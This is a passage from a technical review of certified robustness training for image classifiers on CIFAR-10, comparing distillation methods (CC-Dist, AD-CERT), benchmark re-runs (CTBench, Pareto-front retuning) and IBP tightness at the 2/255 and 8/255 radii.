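The CC-IBP term trains the student to classify correctly under attack and to remain verifiable. The sum pulls the student's features towards the teacher's. The weight β is 5 divided by the number of features, or about 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

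Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's value for a feature is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.5, and the interval limits are 0 and 6. At α = 0.01, the setting for 2/255, the blended limits are 1.485 and 1.545. The penalty is 0.27, close to the 0.25 from the attacked value alone. At α = 0.5, the limits are 0.75 and 3.75, and the penalty rises to 3.06, mostly because the interval is wide. A small α therefore mainly moves the attacked features towards the teacher's, while a large one also narrows the intervals.

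### Controlled comparison at 2/255

De Palma trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times each with the same code, setting β to zero for CC-IBP. CC-Dist averaged 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for CC-IBP. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure, so the gains of 1.8 and 0.9 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

The tuning was slightly uneven. De Palma took α and the penalty on large weights from earlier work on CC-IBP, which if anything favours CC-IBP. But he also trained several teachers and kept the one whose student did best on the test images, and there was no equivalent selection step for CC-IBP.

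CC-IBP can match CC-Dist's clean accuracy without a teacher by using a smaller α, as it did in the 2023 experiments on choosing α. But its certified accuracy is then about three points lower than CC-Dist's.

De Palma also added distillation to three other losses and trained each version four times. For MTL-IBP he used CC-Dist's distillation term. For SABR he computed the feature limits over SABR's small box, and for IBP-R he used only the attacked features. The table gives mean accuracies in percent at 2/255.

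| Loss | Clean, no teacher | Clean, with teacher | Certified, no teacher | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 | 81.59 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 81.69 | 63.21 | 64.09 |
| SABR | 79.38 | 81.22 | 63.54 | 64.33 |
| IBP-R | 79.55 | 80.96 | 60.84 | 61.74 |

The confidence intervals for certified accuracy overlap for SABR and IBP-R. Still, a gain of 0.8 to 0.9 points on all four losses is hard to attribute to chance. The tests are not fully independent, though, because the SABR and MTL-IBP students had the same teacher as CC-Dist. Distillation also helped in single runs on a residual network and on a CNN7 with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

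Distillation adds little training time on CIFAR-10. CC-Dist took 4.5 hours, plus 37 minutes for the teacher, compared with 4.4 hours for CC-IBP. Verification is slower, though, at an estimated 30 hours for the CC-Dist network and 20 for the CC-IBP network.

### What the student takes from the teacher

De Palma's teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% adversarial accuracy. The student from the first of the six runs had 81.55% and 70.71%. Of the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student, so the student's verifiability must come from the hybrid loss. Distillation closes about a fifth of the gap in clean accuracy between the average CC-IBP network and the teacher, and nearly two fifths of the gap in adversarial accuracy.

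The teacher has to be robust. With a teacher from standard training, the student had 81.48% clean accuracy, almost the same as with the adversarially trained teacher. But its certified accuracy was 62.52%, a point lower than CC-IBP reached without a teacher. A plausible reason is that a standard network's features depend on details that an attacker can easily change, so a student that copies them becomes harder to protect.

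The form of the distillation term seems to matter less at this radius. The next table compares alternatives using one run each, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

| What the student matches to the teacher | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended feature limits (CC-Dist) | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| Features on the attacked image | 81.74 | 64.22 |
| Features on the unaltered image | 81.52 | 64.50 |
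| Interval limits of the features only | 79.84 | 63.93 |
| Features one layer earlier | 80.84 | 63.11 |
| Output probabilities | 80.61 | 63.65 |
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51 | 63.50 |

Ordinary feature distillation on clean images did about as well as the full CC-Dist term, so the interval bounds add little at 2/255. This is expected, since their weight is only 0.01.

The weight β, which sets how strongly the student is trained to imitate its teacher, matters more. As De Palma raised β, clean and adversarial accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy peaked and then fell. A student that imitates its teacher too closely seems to become hard to verify, like the teacher.

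### AD-CERT

Melis and colleagues introduced AD-CERT in June 2026, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The student imitates the teacher's output probabilities, and the interval bounds stay in a separate term:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{ver}}(x,y)$$

Here P_t(x) is the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image, P_s(x_adv) is the student's on the attacked image, and L_ver is the ordinary IBP loss. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are. It equals the sum of p_i ln(p_i/q_i) over all classes, and is zero when p and q are equal. MTL-IBP's loss has the same form as AD-CERT's, but with the ordinary attack loss on the correct label in place of the KL term.

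Replacing the label with the teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target. Suppose the teacher assigns a picture of a cat 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog". The KL term is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities under attack, which requires the cat score to exceed the dog score by ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it still pushes the cat score up when the student already gives "cat" 95%, whereas the KL term pushes it down.

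Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and so helps certified training. One could test this by training on fixed soft labels, such as 90% for the correct class on every image, which also give a finite target but need no teacher.

The KL term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss. Only the interval term uses the correct label directly, and its weight is 0.01 at 2/255. So when the teacher misclassifies a training image, the KL term trains the student to make the same mistake.

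Melis and colleagues also trained students without the interval term, using a teacher with 72.41% adversarial accuracy. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on attacked images reached 73.62%, slightly more than the teacher, while one that matched them only on unaltered images reached 30.72%. De Palma's students could learn from features on unaltered images because the CC-IBP loss still exposed them to attacks. Feature distillation on attacked images reached 73.55%, so at this radius both kinds of distillation transfer robustness to attacks about equally well. Any difference between them in certified accuracy must come from how verifiable the students are.

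At 2/255, AD-CERT had a clean accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%. Its certified accuracy was 0.5 points higher than that of De Palma's first CC-Dist run (64.60%), but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

### The claim of 5.40 points

The abstract of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* claims a much larger advantage: distilling output probabilities improves certified accuracy over feature distillation by up to 5.40 points "in a unified setup". The figure is for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where Melis and colleagues trained three methods in CTBench's code with the same teacher, settings and verifier. RSLAD-CERT is their variant of AD-CERT in which the student also matches the teacher on unaltered images.

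| Method | Clean (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| RSLAD-CERT | 79.87 | 68.27 | 64.36 |
| CC-Dist, re-run | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |

(AD-CERT's certified accuracy is slightly higher here than the 65.08% in their main results. The clean accuracy is identical, so this may be the same network verified a second time.)

The 5.40 points are the difference between 65.20% and CC-Dist's 59.80%, which is suspiciously low. It is 4.6 points below De Palma's six-run average for CC-Dist and 3.7 points below his average for CC-IBP without a teacher. The re-run's clean and adversarial accuracies are close to his, so the network resists attacks about as well as the original, but the verifier can prove much less about it.

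Melis and colleagues used AD-CERT's settings for all three methods, and they acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. Their weight on the interval bounds and their penalty on large weights match De Palma's, so they name the teacher as the main remaining difference. But in their own tests at 8/255, changing the teacher moved CC-Dist's certified accuracy by only about one point. The two code bases also handle batch normalization differently, and Melis and colleagues gave branch and bound 400 seconds per image, while De Palma allowed 600. The shorter limit could hurt CC-Dist in particular, because its networks take longer to verify. None of these differences clearly accounts for the 4.6-point gap.

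The 5.40-point figure therefore measures CC-Dist under settings chosen for another method. It is weak evidence that distilling output probabilities works better, especially since De Palma found the opposite. However, his output distillation used a different loss. It compared the teacher's outputs with CC-IBP's blended margins, so the interval bounds entered the distillation term, and it kept the CC-IBP loss on the correct label.

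### How large the gains are

De Palma's confidence interval of ±0.24 points over six runs implies that a single CC-Dist run typically differs from the average by 0.2 to 0.3 points. AD-CERT's result at 2/255 comes from one run, because Melis and colleagues repeated their training only at 8/255. Its lead of 0.65 points over CC-Dist's average is more than chance would usually produce, but the two results also come from different code bases and verifiers.

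A comparison with MTL-IBP in CTBench is more informative, because AD-CERT uses the same code and, at this radius, apparently the same settings. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.67 points higher and its clean accuracy is 0.39 points higher. However, the two results used different verifiers and each comes from a single network, so the teacher's true benefit could be noticeably smaller or larger.

De Palma also compares CC-Dist's gains with those of earlier methods at 2/255, in percentage points.

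| Method | Clean gain | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| STAPS | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| CC-IBP | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| CC-Dist | 1.76 | 0.92 |

The earlier methods' gains come from single runs compared with the best previous method, while CC-Dist's is a difference between two averages. STAPS's certified gain could easily be due to chance. CC-Dist's clean gain is about as large as the other three combined, and its certified gain is similar to SABR's. CC-Dist's improvement is substantial by the standards of this literature, though much smaller than COLT's in 2020.

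CC-Dist has almost no advantage in certified accuracy over the best network trained without a teacher. It averages 64.43%, while CTBench's MTL-IBP network has 64.41%, so careful tuning had already reached that level. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 2.8 points higher than that network's. Measured against CTBench's standard CNN7, CC-Dist reduces the clean-accuracy gap from 12.45 to 9.68 points but leaves the full gap at about 26.8. AD-CERT reduces the full gap to 26.2 points, but its clean-accuracy gap is still 12.1.

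## Two re-runs of the record under equal conditions

Among the main interval-based methods, the best published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 53.97% in 2019, with CROWN-IBP, to more than 63% in 2023, with hybrid losses. Better training accounts for only part of that rise, because verifiers, networks and tuning also improved. Two studies retrained the main methods under common rules. Both found that hybrid losses have a large advantage over plain IBP at this radius, but their results differ on the advantage over CROWN-IBP.

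### Why the published figures do not form a time series

The CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP experiments used the same dataset and radius but had little else in common. For CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues trained Gowal's large network on a long schedule and verified it with their own linear bound. For MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 for 160 epochs with batch normalization in every layer, then ran a complete verifier for up to 1,800 seconds per image.

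Mao and colleagues point out that papers often quote baselines from earlier publications because rerunning them takes too much computation. A new method tested with the newest verifier is then compared with an older method's originally published figure. They also say that the published figures are the best of three training runs, which favours methods whose results vary more.

Tuning differs too. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most publications do not disclose how settings were chosen or which accuracy they were meant to raise. De Palma's team tuned MTL-IBP for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, while CTBench used certified accuracy alone.

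### One code base and one verifier

For CTBench, Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one code base, all with CNN7 and the same initialization and verification procedure. For each method, they ran a grid search over the penalty on large weights, the balance between clean and robust loss, and the method's own parameters, although they kept some values from the literature to save computation.

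While building this code, they found two faults in how earlier implementations handled batch normalization. During training, a batch normalization layer normally rescales its values using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images, and it also keeps running averages of both for later use.

One fault in earlier code arises with gradient accumulation, the usual remedy when a batch is too large for the computer's memory. This method processes the batch in parts and adds up the gradients before changing the weights. The earlier code computed separate statistics for each part, so when a batch of 128 images was split into four, each set of statistics came from only 32 images and was noisier than it should have been. Mao's team instead computes the statistics once over the full batch.

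The other fault was that the statistics changed within a single training step. Typically, the attack and the robust loss used the running averages, while the clean loss used the current batch. Suppose a hidden value is 3, the running mean is 1, the batch mean is 2 and both standard deviations are 1. The layer then outputs 2 for the robust loss and 1 for the clean loss, so the two losses are computed on slightly different networks. Mao's team uses the statistics of the current clean batch for everything, which also allows the two losses to be mixed properly.

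Mao and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the repairs from that of the tuning, because the repairs also made new settings possible. In one test on handwritten digits, with IBP at ε = 0.3, most of the improvement came from tuning. Certified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.18% with the same settings in the new code, then to 93.80% with further tuning.

A comparison on a smaller, five-layer network suggests the opposite. With the same settings in both code bases, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% in CTBench and 81.81% in De Palma's code, while MTL-IBP reached 92.49% and 91.45%. But Mao's team had tuned those settings in CTBench, its own code, so the comparison favours CTBench. Kaulen and colleagues consider it unclear whether any of the approaches to batch normalization makes a decisive difference.

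### What changed in CTBench

The table compares CTBench's CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 with the published ones, in percent. The last column is the average over three training runs.

| Method | Clean, published | Clean, CTBench | Certified, published | Certified, CTBench | Certified, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 67.49 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 55.32 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 67.60 | 53.97 | 57.11 | 56.69 |
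| SABR | 79.24 | 77.86 | 62.84 | 63.61 | 63.62 |
| TAPS | 75.09 | 74.44 | 61.56 | 61.27 | 61.37 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 77.05 | 62.98 | 64.21 | 63.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 78.82 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 64.00 |

Certified accuracy rose for every method except TAPS, but clean accuracy fell for every method except IBP. STAPS, for example, gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy and lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy. Some of the improvement therefore came from trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

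The main results for IBP, CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP are also 0.4 to 0.7 points above their averages. Mao and colleagues used the same random seed for every main experiment, and that seed seems to have been lucky for these three methods.

The re-run did not produce a better CROWN-IBP network at this radius than an older one. Certified accuracy rose by 3.14 points, but it is still a point below the 58.19% that Müller and colleagues certified on the older network with the same verifier, and clean accuracy is about four points lower.

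The six networks mostly succeed and fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 test images, all six networks were certified on 4,311 and none on 2,350. If their failures were independent, Mao's team would have expected these counts to be about 507 and 35. The methods' results therefore differ on only about a third of the images.

Copying results between papers has introduced at least one error. In a table of published results, De Palma pairs CTBench's clean accuracy for CROWN-IBP with the 2019 certified accuracy of 53.97%, instead of CTBench's 57.11%. With the wrong number, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in CTBench would appear to be 10.44 points instead of 7.30.

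### From single results to Pareto fronts

CTBench still represents each method by one network, so its comparisons depend on what each network was tuned for. Its MTL-IBP network has higher certified accuracy than the original, but its sum of clean and certified accuracy is 0.12 points lower (143.23 against 143.35).

Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts, so they don't have to choose a goal. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network of that method dominates. Neither of the two MTL-IBP networks above dominates the other, so both could be on the same front.

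Kaulen's team searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far. Each search starts with 10 random settings. The program then fits a statistical model to each of the two accuracies to predict how untested settings would perform and how uncertain each prediction is. It trains a network with the most promising setting, adds the result to the data and repeats until it has tried 100 settings. The team ran three such searches for each method on each benchmark, 300 trials in all, and combined the results.

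The program measures a new network's promise by how much it is likely to enlarge the area under the front. Suppose the only network so far has 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, which gives an area of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. A network with 82% and 58% would add 0.02 × 0.58 = 0.0116. One with 79% and 59% would add nothing, because the existing network is better on both measures.

Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so Kaulen's team measured certified accuracy during the search with fast incomplete verifiers. They ran αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, only on networks from the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 2/255, they also restricted the search to networks with at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

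### The retuned networks

The table shows three networks from each front at 2/255, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent.

| Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
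| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |

CROWN-IBP improved the most. The network in the middle of its front has the same certified accuracy that CTBench reported, but ten points higher clean accuracy. Plain IBP also improved, and its network with 75.26% clean accuracy dominates the CROWN-IBP network published in 2019.

Much of this improvement seems to come from κ, the weight on the clean loss. Gowal and colleagues lowered κ gradually during training, but later work, including that of Shi and colleagues, dropped the clean loss from IBP and CROWN-IBP altogether. Kaulen and colleagues found that κ was one of the most important settings for both methods. In the CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy, the clean loss still has at least 63% of the weight at the end of the ramp in ε. CTBench's grid allowed at most 30%, which excludes this setting.

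The two studies also used different versions of CROWN-IBP. CTBench used loss fusion, which bounds the whole loss in one backward pass, while Kaulen's team left it out on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. The 3.8-point difference between their best certified accuracies therefore cannot be attributed to tuning alone.

A difference in code is a less likely explanation. Kaulen's team trained networks with the older published settings in their own code and got results similar to those in the original papers. For IBP, they got 67.35% clean and 53.21% certified accuracy with an incomplete verifier, compared with the published 66.84% and 52.85%.

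The combined front of all four methods consists of SABR and MTL-IBP networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary, with SABR stronger on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 0.12 points between the two methods' best networks, which is well within the variation between training runs. SABR's advantage at high clean accuracy is clearer, since its middle network has a certified accuracy 1.3 points higher than that of the MTL-IBP network with 81.54% clean accuracy.

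That SABR network also comes close to the 2026 distillation results without a teacher. It reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, while CC-Dist averages 81.59% and 64.43% over six runs. However, the SABR figures come from a single run that Kaulen's team selected from a large search. De Palma found that a teacher improves SABR too, so distillation might still help after retuning.

### How much of the published lead survives

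MTL-IBP's published lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was 9.27 points (63.24 − 53.97). After retuning, the lead is 3.60 points (64.54 − 60.94). The next table gives the same calculation for IBP and for clean accuracy. It uses the MTL-IBP network with 64.54% certified accuracy and, for each of the other two methods, the network with the highest certified accuracy.

| MTL-IBP's lead, in points | Published | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
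|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, over CROWN-IBP | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.60 |
| Certified, over IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 |
| Clean, over CROWN-IBP | 8.59 | 11.22 | 3.54 |
| Clean, over IBP | 13.27 | 11.33 | 10.69 |

After retuning, hybrid losses keep about four fifths of their lead in certified accuracy over IBP, which trains on intervals alone, but only two fifths of their lead over CROWN-IBP. The old comparison therefore greatly overstated the progress since 2019, though the advantage over IBP is mostly real.

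Judging by Müller's result with MN-BaB, a complete verifier adds about 4.2 points to CROWN-IBP's 2019 figure without any new training. The other 2.8 points of CROWN-IBP's increase, from 58.19% to 60.94%, come from the new network, the new recipe and the tuning together. MTL-IBP gained 1.3 points over the same period. MTL-IBP's lead therefore shrank by 4.2 + 2.8 − 1.3 = 5.7 points, and the verifier accounts for the largest part of that. This split is approximate because the network Müller's team verified did not exactly match the published one.

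A stronger verifier also helped IBP, though less. IBP's published certified accuracy of 52.85% seems to come from an incomplete verifier. Verifying CTBench's IBP network with MN-BaB instead of interval bounds added 1.8 points. This is more than half of the 3.1-point rise in IBP's certified accuracy between the original paper and the re-runs.

Retuning also widened CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP. In the original papers and in CTBench, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was only 1.1 points higher. In the results of Kaulen and colleagues, its certified accuracy is 5.0 points higher and its clean accuracy 7.2 points higher. The best CROWN-IBP network used the tighter linear bound until the end of training, so training with a tighter bound seems to produce a better network at this small radius, as Zhang and colleagues originally found.

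Another measurement in CTBench may help explain why IBP stays behind. Mao and colleagues compared the widths of the best possible output bounds and the interval bounds, using a linear approximation of each network around an image. A ratio near 1 means that the intervals are almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the weights. At 2/255, networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had a lower ratio, and for the best ones it was close to zero. Plain IBP raises this ratio, while hybrid losses allow looser intervals and rely on the complete verifier to compensate.

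### Wider, deeper and smaller networks

Nearly all of these results are for CNN7, so the ranking of methods might depend on that network. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search at 2/255 with a five-layer and a nine-layer network, and with versions of CNN7 that have half or twice as many filters in each convolutional layer. They cut the verification time limit to 300 seconds per image for this experiment.

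The wide CNN7 gave very strong results for every method, in line with earlier work that recommended it, but other architectures also contributed to the combined fronts. The standard CNN7 supplied more than half of SABR's front, especially at high certified accuracy, and three networks on MTL-IBP's. The five-layer architecture supplied one network each for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues mention no contribution from the nine-layer or the narrow architecture.

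These results may understate the value of width. A larger network usually takes longer to verify, and every timeout counts against it, so the shorter limit probably favours small networks. Wide networks also take longer to tune. The 300 trials for MTL-IBP took 409 hours with the wide CNN7, 237 with the standard CNN7 and 114 with the five-layer network.

### Verification time

Verification used even more computation than tuning. At 2/255, the searches for all four methods took about 880 hours on the standard CNN7. Complete verification of a few dozen networks from the fronts then took about 3,900 hours, or more than five months on a single GPU.

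Most of this time goes to images that the verifier never decides. Kaulen's team therefore tried shorter limits.

| Method, at 2/255 | Hours at 1,000 seconds per image | Hours at 100 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 208 |
| SABR | 1,585 | 227 |

The shorter limit reduced the time by a factor of 6.3 for MTL-IBP and 7.0 for SABR, less than the "order of magnitude" that Kaulen and colleagues claim. Longer limits raised certified accuracy somewhat but rarely changed which networks were on the front. A limit of 100 seconds therefore seems enough to rank networks on CIFAR-10, though not to report the highest possible certified accuracy.

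With a limit of 600 seconds per image, the MTL-IBP networks that De Palma retrained averaged 63.21% certified accuracy, almost the same as the original 63.24% with 1,800 seconds. This suggests that differences in the time limits used since 2022, mostly between 600 and 1,800 seconds, have distorted the record much less than the earlier change from incomplete to complete verifiers.

### Tuning on the test set

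Both re-runs chose their settings based on accuracy on the same images they used for the final results. Most earlier papers seem to have done the same. CTBench calls these images the validation set, but CIFAR-10 has only a training set and a test set. Kaulen and colleagues count CTBench among the studies that tuned on the test set.

The best of many results is partly due to luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, each with a true certified accuracy of 64%, and chance moves each measured result by a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of the ten will then show about 64.6% on average. A researcher who reports that number overstates the accuracy by 0.6 points, even though every measurement was correct.

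The usual remedy is to choose the settings on separate images and use the test set only once at the end. To do this, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for tuning and repeated the whole search. At 2/255, the resulting front was worse for all four methods. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

The size of the overestimate is less certain. If the networks trained only on the remaining 40,000 images, some of the drop would come from having less data. De Palma's team found almost no overestimate in a similar check in 2023, but that check covered only the choice of α. Kaulen's team tuned about a dozen settings at once, which gave them many more chances to pick settings that happened to score well.

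Test-set tuning probably affects comparisons within a re-run less than it affects the accuracies themselves, because every method gets the same number of trials. It is more of a problem for comparisons over time. If later researchers tried more settings than earlier ones, luck inflates their published results more, and the record shows more progress than there was.

### Where conditions were still unequal

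Chance still affects the comparison in both studies. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting once during the search, then trained the selected ones with three random seeds. When they averaged the runs, some networks on the original fronts were worse than others on both accuracies. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, so they disregard differences smaller than that. A lead of 3.60 points is well above this threshold, but most differences among the hybrid methods are not.

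The fast verifiers used during the search may have put MTL-IBP at a disadvantage. The rank correlation between the fast and complete results, where 1 means identical rankings, was only 0.33 for ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, compared with 0.85 for CROWN-IBP. The search may therefore have discarded MTL-IBP networks that would have ranked highly under complete verification. CTBench's own MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of only 23.31% with CROWN-IBP's bound, so it might have missed the 40% minimum, although the search also used the full CROWN bound.

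The search range may have limited MTL-IBP too. Its network with the highest clean accuracy used α = 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed. Lower values put more weight on the attack and usually raise clean accuracy, so SABR's apparent advantage there may partly reflect this limit on α.

CROWN-IBP may still have room to improve. In the last quarter of the search, the area under its front grew by 2.9%, while MTL-IBP's did not grow. MTL-IBP's remaining lead of 3.60 points could therefore be too small, because the search missed good MTL-IBP networks, or too large, because it stopped before finding the best CROWN-IBP ones.

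Kaulen's team also kept De Palma's batch normalization rules for SABR and MTL-IBP but those of Shi and colleagues for IBP and CROWN-IBP. They used batches of 512 images to save time, although their preliminary tests had shown that large batches hurt certified training. Their search left out TAPS and STAPS. Neither re-run included COLT, IBP-R or the distillation methods of 2026, so comparing those methods with the retuned ones still relies on results from different laboratories.

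## CIFAR-10 at the larger radius of 8/255

At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly moved since 2021. It remains at about 35% for every method based on interval bounds, although networks trained for this radius have become more accurate on ordinary images. At 2/255, by contrast, better training has clearly raised certified accuracy, even after retuning.

### Certified accuracy since 2018

The table lists the headline CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, as first published.

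| Year | Method | Certified (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 32.04 | – |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 33.06 | +1.02 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP, version of Xu and colleagues | 33.38 | +0.32 |
| 2021 | IBP, recipe of Shi and colleagues | 34.97 | +1.59 |
| 2022 | SABR | 35.13 | +0.16 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 35.44 | +0.31 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 35.52 | +0.08 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 35.84 | +0.32 |

Certified accuracy at 8/255 rose by 2.9 points in the first three years and by 0.9 in the next five. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 12.2 points higher than that of the same 2021 IBP recipe.

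Even the 0.9-point gain may be mostly luck. The CC-Dist figure is the first of six runs, for which De Palma gives an average of 35.05% with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50. Single runs typically differ from the average by about half a point, more than any step in the table since 2021. The 2021 figure was the best of five runs that averaged 34.42%, so the gain between the two averages is about 0.6 points. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also reports 35.60% for AD-CERT, from its controlled comparison with CC-Dist.

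Some of the gain may come from verification. The 2021 figure seems to use interval bounds alone, while branch and bound added about one point to the MTL-IBP result. That is twice the difference between the two results, so the hybrid loss may not have improved certified accuracy at this radius.

A stronger verifier would add at most 0.85 points to the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy, because the network correctly classifies only 36.69% of images under AutoAttack. At 2/255, the gap between AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy is 3.3 points. Nearly all the images without a proof at 8/255 lack one because the network misclassifies them, either unaltered or under attack.

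### Clean accuracy did improve

CTBench's retuned networks at 8/255 have almost the same certified accuracy but quite different clean accuracies.

| Method | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever certified more | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 |

Plain IBP's certified accuracy is 0.13 points lower than MTL-IBP's, a difference of 13 of the 10,000 test images, and its clean accuracy is 5.8 points lower. On this evidence, five years of work on hybrid losses improved clean accuracy but barely changed certified accuracy.

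Kaulen and colleagues compared whole Pareto fronts and confirm that the methods converge on the same certified accuracy, but they find much smaller differences in clean accuracy than earlier work suggested. All four methods they tested contribute to the combined front at 8/255. IBP and CROWN-IBP make up the part with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better where certified accuracy is high. CTBench's table gives the opposite impression of IBP, probably because CTBench tuned for certified accuracy alone.

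Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at larger radii "has stalled", with only marginal improvement since IBP began. Performance does seem to have stalled. The improvement is marginal when compared with retuned IBP, but the published record rose by nearly four points from the 2018 result, mostly through better recipes for IBP itself. The true level may also be lower than the table suggests, because fronts tuned on separate validation images were worse at this radius too.

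Distillation raised clean accuracy slightly further. In De Palma's six-run comparison, CC-Dist averaged 55.18% clean accuracy and CC-IBP 54.13%, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Their certified accuracies, 35.05% and 34.89%, are indistinguishable. Adding a teacher to SABR or MTL-IBP raised average clean accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points and lowered average certified accuracy by about 0.1, but these changes are all within the noise.

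The students are still much less accurate than their teachers. De Palma's teacher had 78.16% clean and 41.62% adversarial accuracy, and the student from his first run had 55.13% and 36.80%. He suggests that distillation helps less at 8/255 because the teacher and student are less alike at that radius.

Experiments in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* suggest that the interval term lowers accuracy. A student that only matched its teacher's probabilities under attack had 77.08% clean and 41.64% adversarial accuracy. AD-CERT, which adds the interval term, had 53.69% and 36.69%. The two students had different teachers, so the comparison is approximate, but a 23-point loss in clean accuracy is far too large for the different teachers to explain. The corresponding loss at 2/255 is about nine points.

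The form of distillation matters more at this radius than at 2/255. Without the interval term, a student trained to match its teacher's features under attack had only 37.49% adversarial accuracy, five points below its teacher, although the same technique had worked well at the smaller radius. This may be one reason CC-Dist gains so little. In the controlled comparison, CC-Dist had 54.32% clean and 34.55% certified accuracy, against 53.49% and 35.60% for AD-CERT. RSLAD-CERT, the variant that also matches the teacher on unaltered images, had 53.95% and 35.19%.

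### The hybrid loss moves back towards IBP

At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues gave the interval loss in MTL-IBP a weight of 0.004. At 8/255 they gave it 0.5.

With a weight of 0.004, the attack loss counts 249 times as much as the interval loss, while with 0.5 the two count equally. The interval loss is never lower than the loss on an attack within ε, so with equal weights it makes up at least half of the total. MTL-IBP at 8/255 is therefore much closer to plain IBP than it would be with a weight of 0.004, and it isn't surprising that the two methods certify about the same number of images.

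Methods that keep the interval term weak have done badly at 8/255. COLT, which uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R, which uses them only in a light penalty, both did well at 2/255. At 8/255 their published certified accuracies are 26.7% and 27.9%, well below that of plain IBP. De Palma left IBP-R out of his distillation experiments at this radius because of its poor results.

### Propagation tightness

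It is harder to explain why a large radius should require such strong pressure from the interval term. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) approaches this question through propagation tightness τ, which CTBench also reports. τ is the width of the best possible output bounds divided by the width of IBP's bounds, so it equals 1 when IBP is exact.

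For a network of two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and the same radius for every input, tightness has a simple formula:

$$\tau = \frac{|W_2W_1|\,\mathbf 1}{|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\mathbf 1}$$

Here **1** is a vector of ones, and the division is done separately for each output. The numerator multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. The denominator takes absolute values first, as IBP does, so they cannot cancel.

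Suppose one input feeds two hidden units with weights 3 and 1, and the output subtracts the second unit from the first. Raising the input by 1 raises the output by 3 − 1 = 2, but IBP widens the interval's radius by 3 + 1 = 4, so τ is 0.5. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves τ unchanged, so shrinking the weights makes the intervals narrower but not more accurate.

In a ReLU network, τ varies from image to image. Mao and colleagues estimate it by dropping the units that are inactive on an image and treating the rest as linear, which is exact for small enough changes to the image. On a small MNIST network, the estimate was within 0.5% of the true value for all radii up to the one used in training.

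### What exact intervals require of the weights

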